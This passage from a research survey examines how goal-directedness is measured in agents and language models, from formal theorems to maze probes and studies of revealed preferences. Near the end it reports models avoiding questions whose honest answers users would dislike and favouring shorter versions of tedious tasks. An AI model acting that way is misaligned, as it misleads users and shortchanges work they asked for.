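It is also surprising that a policy that takes the best action at least nine times in ten scores only 2.4 for the true reward. This is probably because MEG's predicted agents make serious mistakes much less often than harmless ones, whereas an ε-greedy policy's random steps are as likely to go toward the cliff as in any other direction. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' grid make all mistakes equally often, so their method would probably find this policy much more goal-directed. The tester is therefore also free to choose which kind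 of mistake to expect from an agent.

Finally, an observer can't calculate MEG from a record of behaviour alone, because they also need to know how other policies would have done in the same environment. That is easy to work out for go but much harder for an agent that deals with customers. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

### Every deterministic policy has a goal

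MEG assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and that the system's beliefs about it are correct. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop this assumption and ask which beliefs and goals an observer could attribute to a system. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but nothing about its inner workings.

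The observer attributes a *teleo-environment* to the system, an imaginary world that receives the system's actions and sends it inputs. At each step, this world may register a success, which the system never observes. The attribution is permissible if no other policy has a better chance than the system's of succeeding at least once. The imaginary world represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the real one.

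The main theorem of *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) is that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. To prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, the paper uses a variant of the reward that rewards a policy for whatever it does. The environment sends random inputs and registers a success with probability ¾ at each step, until it receives an action that the given policy wouldn't take, after which success is impossible. The given policy eventually succeeds, but any other policy might deviate before its first success and then never succeed.

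A policy that makes random choices can't be uniquely optimal. It is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well.

By this theorem, the thermostat behaves as if it believed that an inspector would never approve it again after one wrong response. The same kind of description fits the thermostat with reversed wires and a timer that ignores the room. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say it poses a challenge for tests like Orseau and colleagues', because behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no special feature apart from being deterministic.

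The challenge is real but limited. Orseau and colleagues ask whether goals that seemed plausible beforehand fit a system better than devices do, not just whether some goal fits it. Those goals needn't include ones that involve a belief in an all-powerful inspector, though the theorem does show that only the prior can exclude them. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to judge which attributions are better, and they doubt that beliefs of this kind will often help to explain a real agent.

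They also prove that after each step, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment, which shows how attributed beliefs should change. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the odd addition that the system must assume it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose that after the first step, a system can't tell whether it is in world X (probability 0.9) or world Y (probability 0.1). If it is in X, it has already succeeded, and action A would bring another success. If it is in Y, it hasn't succeeded yet and needs action B. Since only one success counts, it should choose B, even though X is nine times as likely.

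This rule can fail for systems with limited abilities. If a system has limited memory, random behaviour can also be uniquely optimal for a goal. For example, a driver with no memory has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but all exits look the same. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so the best policy is to toss a coin at each exit. A driver who could count would do best with a deterministic policy. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits could help to decide which goal attributions are reasonable.

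### Reading internal states as beliefs

An observer who can look inside a system can use its internal states as evidence, as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to each internal state. The map is consistent if the assigned belief always changes according to Bayes' rule as the system's state changes.

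Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that stores only how many more heads than tails it has observed. Suppose it is watching one of two equally likely coins, which land heads ⅔ and ⅓ of the time. A count of d can then be read as odds of 2^d to 1 in favour of the first coin, and each toss changes the count exactly as it should change the odds. But if the coins land heads ¾ and ¼ of the time, the same count can equally well be read as odds of 3^d to 1. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics alone can't determine the correct interpretation, though they do limit the possibilities. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, but a finite machine can have a non-trivial one only if some changes of state are impossible.

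In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has only indirect evidence about the state of the world. By their definition, a machine solves a POMDP if its states represent consistent beliefs about the hidden state and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The beliefs may still be false. The agent is then the machine together with the interpretation. Unlike Dennett, Biehl and Virgo check whether the attribution is coherent rather than whether it predicts better than physics does.

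Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to control in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but many simple devices seem to work without one. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connected interpretation maps with control theory, but assumed that the controller can observe everything it controls. The newer theorem doesn't need that assumption.

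In the newer theorem, an observer first picks which joint states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if these states include a set R that the agent and environment never leave once in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in R. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, so every good regulator has a model in this sense. Even a doorstop has one, but its belief never changes because it has only one state.

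The six-state thermostat shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the goal is a comfortable or warm room. If R contains all four joint states that meet this goal, the heater believes that the room is comfortable or warm, whether the heater is on or off. If R excludes "comfortable, on", the system still never leaves R, but when the heater is on it now believes that the room is warm, even though the heater, the room and the goal are unchanged. In the four-state thermostat, the only set that the system never leaves is the whole cycle, so the heater is a good regulator only for a goal that permits every state.

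Virgo and colleagues list three choices the observer must make, which are where the agent's boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. They suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible combination of these choices at once, or by giving each combination a numerical score. Studying every combination would avoid an arbitrary choice but wouldn't by itself distinguish an agent from an ordinary object, though a score might if someone could justify it.

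### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their counterexamples concern MEG, which handles some of these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest.

They first imagine the mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal, and the mouse seems to have a goal that it can't affect. But MEG is 0 here. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is always 0 for something a system can't influence, because every policy has the same expected utility and the only prediction left is random choice. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed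 toward the cheese. That is true but isn't a problem for MEG, because the score measures evidence for the goal, and the mouse's behaviour provides none here.

The example does raise a different problem. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the empty grid, and most people would say it was looking for cheese, but MEG is still 0 for that goal. Attributing a false belief to the mouse, as McGregor and colleagues' framework permits, would allow for its mistake, but one would then need some way to exclude the thermostat's inspector.

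In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every policy leads to the same utility, so the MEG score is 0 by definition. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem covers this case depends on how one draws the causal model, since the mouse's choices do lead to the black hole, but the score is 0 with or without an arrow from the choice to the outcome. Their stone that craves cheese also scores 0, because it has only one option. For such cases, Rajcic and Søgaard also see promise in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow.

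The question of how finely to specify a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein, or an end to its hunger, and might want it now or only for later. If every piece in the experiment is cheddar, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. An experimenter can offer mozzarella to find out whether the mouse wants only cheddar, but still won't know whether it would also go for buffalo mozzarella.

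In MEG's CliffWorld experiment, the policy that was optimal for a goal of four squares scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for the utility function that the search found, which was a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set. The theorem about the pipes shows that a means can score at least as high as the end it serves. Both results are acceptable if the purpose is prediction, since the narrower goal predicts the behaviour better. But the score doesn't show what the system would do with a new kind of cheese or a new goal square.

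Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each respond to what the other does. The causal diagrams MEG uses can't contain loops, and methods from game theory that can handle mutual influence quickly require too much computation. This is a serious limit for agents that reason about one another. It matters less for a single frozen policy, because an observer can treat the other mouse as part of the environment as long as that mouse's rule is also fixed.

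They think that looking for goals inside a system doesn't solve these problems. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may contain no representation of cheese. They also report an experiment in which classifiers failed to recognize a network's task from its weights. They would rather run agents in realistic simulations and observe how goal-directed behaviour develops, including how persistent it is and how it responds to norms. They don't object to the existing measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are suitable.

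Simulation is a sensible way to find out what an agent does, and it avoids guessing the agent's goal from a few examples. But persistence means continuing to pursue something despite obstacles, so measuring it still requires deciding what the agent is pursuing and how specifically to describe it.

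## Tests of goal-directedness on trained networks and language models

A Go program that looked up every move in an enormous table could play the same moves as one that searches for a winning move. Behavioural tests can't distinguish the two, so some researchers look for goals in a system's internal workings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal. The program that uses the table fails this test, even though filling in the table probably required a search.

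The post draws an analogy with two kinds of automaton. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once and accepts its input if any path succeeds, while a deterministic one follows a single path. A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to check whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1. A deterministic one needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states but gives the same answers. Calling a machine nondeterministic can therefore be a claim about the shortest description of its behaviour or a claim about its parts.

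The post conjectures that a system that behaves as if it had a goal will usually contain one, at least if the goal is complicated and the environment varied. Its example of a possible exception is a maze solver that might use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. A commenter objected that the two methods would produce different behavior in some mazes that nobody had tried. If so, inspecting the solver's internals is partly a shortcut for testing it on more mazes.

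### Do models use the abilities they have?

To keep limited ability from looking like a missing goal, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* first measures what a model can do:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ the average for random choices, and R_c the best average the model's measured abilities would allow. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

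The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With three blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 16.25 cm. If a model's measuring errors would limit it to 16 cm and it averages 15.6 cm, it gains 0.6 cm over random choice out of a possible 1 cm, so its score is 0.6.

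A second task gives the model the block heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also requires the model to build the towers while random actions and excerpts from Wikipedia interfere, and a fourth adds measuring the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks such as measuring a single block.

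Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. On the third task, both scored very high even though they did not build perfect towers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

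Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. Long conversations don't fully explain such failures, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

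The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But the researchers supplied the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once may be only weakly directed at building a good tower, or it may be sensibly trading some of the tower's quality for a shorter answer.

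The result also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a heater is stuck on and the proposed goal is a cold room. The heater achieves this 0% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If its abilities include only what it can do while stuck, the best possible result is also 0%, and GD = −0.5 / −0.5 = 1, so the heater counts as fully goal-directed toward a cold room. If its abilities include switching off, the best possible result is 100%, and GD = −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. Measuring the abilities separately, as the researchers did, avoids the first result, but someone still has to decide which subtasks make up a task.

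### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on moving through a grid to a goal square. The model receives the whole grid as text and chooses one step at a time. The tests cover five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids per combination and ten runs per grid.

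The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. It also fell as the walls became denser and, mainly on the larger grids, as the distance to the goal grew. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's moves and those of an optimal policy rose with grid size, wall density and distance to the goal. This divergence is 0 when the two have the same probability of choosing each move. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

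A useless key had more influence on the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went toward the key. In other grids, which had two equally short paths to the goal and a key on one of them, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

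This pull toward keys didn't come from the prompt, so it is some evidence of a goal that the model brought to the task. But the researchers had to suspect the pull before they could design the test, because they put the key there to check for it.

### Reading the agent's map

The same researchers then tested whether the model's internal activations encode the maze. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations and predict some fact about its input, to identify what was in each square. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer correctly identified 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The probe with the hidden layer usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was much less reliable at identifying walls.

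The map that the probe decodes could show whether a wrong move comes from a false belief. If the move would be optimal on that map, the model may be pursuing the goal but mistaken about where things are.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that would be right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
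| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves would be right on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but some of these matches could be luck. On a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on an inaccurate map. In the densest mazes, which have no loops, only one direction is right, and the percentage is much lower.

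The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map at every density except 0.4. The researchers attribute this to reducing the blurred decoded map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded map did better than the real grid. But with more candidate positions, more moves are right for at least one of them, so part of this improvement would occur with any map.

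The results also depend on whether the decoders are applied before or after the model reasons about its next move. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a decoder trained to predict the model's next moves improved from 41.5% to 66.5% on the first move. Before the reasoning, this decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but a decoder with access only to the general direction of the goal would also easily beat random guessing.

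An observer still has to supply a goal after decoding a map from the model's internals, because the map gives an optimal move only if the observer assumes that the model is trying to reach the goal square.

### Changing the map

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the map that the probes read, the researchers ran the model on a second grid with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the original one. If the model uses the map, its moves should then suit the second grid.

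Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map did not affect the model's moves. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it chooses a move. Replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the grid is almost the same as giving it a different grid, so this result shows little about how the model represents the goal. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the map plays a causal role.

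Even a successful intervention of this kind would change a belief rather than a goal, as with the agent's estimate of the coin's location. Changing the goal would require finding activations that, for example, make the model avoid the square while its map stays the same.

### Classifying how a policy came about

One can also test for goal-directedness without naming a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare different ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random, and another is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. The score is

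G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions therefore scores high. Calculating G exactly is usually impossible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish policies that came from a reward from those that did not. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of having come from a reward, they estimate G as p / (1 − p).

We can work out G for the thermostat by hand. Suppose each step consists of the heater's response and the resulting temperature, and only the long-run average reward counts. The heater can follow any of four fixed rules, each with a probability of ¼ if the rule is picked at random. We can assign rewards either to temperatures or to changes in temperature, such as cold to warm.

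| Heater | G, rewards for changes | G, rewards for temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| stuck on | 1.42 | 2 |
| stuck off | 1.42 | 2 |
| working thermostat | 1.17 | 0 |
| thermostat with its wires reversed | 0 | 0 |

The reversed thermostat keeps a cold room cold and a warm room warm. Any reward that makes one of these behaviors best in the long run makes the other a mistake. G therefore distinguishes the reversed thermostat from the working one when rewards are given for changes in temperature, which many other measures fail to do. But when rewards are given for the temperatures themselves, the working thermostat also scores 0, because alternating between cold and warm is never best. Xu and Rivera use both kinds of reward, in different experiments. The broken heaters score highest in both columns.

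In random environments with ten states, the most informative feature for the classifier was whether a policy ever stays in the same state forever, which policies trained for a reward do less often. A harder test used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the altered policy about as goal-directed as the original. Xu and Rivera count this as negative evidence and call their other tests in this environment inconclusive.

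For language models, they compared dense and sparse training signals, on the theory that a policy trained for rare rewards has to plan further ahead. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting its predictions for either every token (a piece of text) or only one or ten random tokens per problem. They then trained a classifier on the models' activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It ranked the one-token models as sparsest, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones, and classified the dense models with over 70% accuracy. It also classified a model trained by direct preference optimization, which gives one signal per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

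The classifier seems to detect how much feedback a model received, which isn't obviously a sign of a goal. A model that learns from one random token per problem is still learning to predict the next token, only with fewer corrections. Pigozzi and Levin's measure of causal emergence has a similar limitation, since it tracks the course of training but doesn't identify the policy's goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to check which models are goal-directed, and that the classifier may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning.

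### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether classifiers could recognize a network's task from its raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. Linear and nonlinear classifiers both did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have too many possible implementations to be directly encoded.

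The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Suppose a network has two hidden units that multiply the input x by 2 and by 3, and an output that adds 1 times the first and 5 times the second, giving 2x + 15x = 17x. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights from (2, 3, 1, 5) to (3, 2, 5, 1), but the result is still 17x. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. In a linear network, doubling a weight going into a unit and halving the one coming out also leaves the result unchanged. A probe that treats each position in the list as having a fixed meaning will struggle even if every network computes the same thing.

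In this example, multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 17 in every version. The same calculation on Rajcic and Søgaard's networks would give the line that separates the two clouds, which is a much better input for a probe. If the networks had no hidden units, their weights already describe that line, and the probes' failure would suggest that the two tasks had similar solutions or that the probes were poor. An even simpler test is to give each network points from both tasks and see which it classifies correctly. If one line solves both tasks, no test of the finished network can show which task it learned, and the probes' failure is unrelated to how networks encode goals.

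Xu and Rivera's experiment mostly avoids this problem. All their language models started from the same network, so a given unit probably has a similar role in each. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument applies more strongly to networks trained separately, where a probe that works on one may fail on another. They also cite an experiment in which cells in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal, so even a well-designed probe might be measuring the wrong thing.

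### Errors with a direction

A system with the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors average out to zero scores 1.

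Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could just mean that hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

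Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction extrapolates far from 2025 models and tasks with known answers. They note that bias exists only relative to a target, which here was the correct answer or a passed test.

The thermostat shows how much the incoherence score depends on the chosen target. If a warm room counts as 1, a cold room counts as 0, and the target is a warm room, the average at random moments in the thermostat's cycle is 0.5. Bias² and variance are then both 0.25, and incoherence is 0.5. A heater controlled by a coin toss gets the same score, although the thermostat is perfectly regular. If the target is instead a change in temperature each time the heater responds, the thermostat makes no errors. A model that consistently pursued a goal nobody had thought of could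 therefore also look incoherent.

### Preferences that nobody predicted

Studies of preferences need less of a hypothesis, because researchers can offer a model many pairs of options and see how it ranks them. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three. Economists require choices to meet conditions such as the absence of cycles before they describe them by a utility function, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests for six such conditions. For open-weight models, it reads a utility index from the model's internal computation instead of inferring one from choices, though researchers still have to decide that this signal represents utility.

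However, consistent choices on a fixed list may not reflect general values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied details of the statements offered to models and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Reasoning before answering seemed to matter more for coherence than model size.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models chose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

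Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for a dispreferred one, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with the same task without one. Consequences could also affect their work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor when winning would fund something harmful. The fitted utilities therefore predicted what the models chose but not how well they worked. They would count as goals only in a narrow sense, in which a goal guides one kind of choice and nothing else.

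In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers the user would not want to hear. Among professional tasks from nine sectors, technical and scientific work ranked highest and real estate lowest.

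Nothing obvious in the models' training explains their dislike of real estate, so in that sense it is a discovery. But the nine sectors came from an existing benchmark, and the test could not have detected a preference for anything outside them. The choice of objects in Brown and Young's mazes limits the preferences that could be found there in the same way.

Wang and colleagues came closer to finding a goal that nobody had proposed when they let the models write about anything they liked. They then had a language model turn these texts into questions that would elicit similar answers, and mixed them with real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to all nine categories of real ones, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale that chess players use. (A gap of 600 points means winning about 97% of the time.)

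This is the only experiment here in which the content of the preferred option came from the models themselves. The preference may simply reflect writing quality, since Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions, and a language model's questions are probably better written than the average Quora post. A model may also choose a question because it was already likely to produce the answer. One could test these explanations by having the same language model write questions about other topics, or by making the favoured topics harder to reach and seeing whether the models do the extra work.

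The free writing required no list of options, and Wang and colleagues also gave the models open-ended sessions with a web browser and a command line. But before 20 essays or sessions can be evidence of a goal, their common features have to be described. Wang and colleagues used two other language models to do this.
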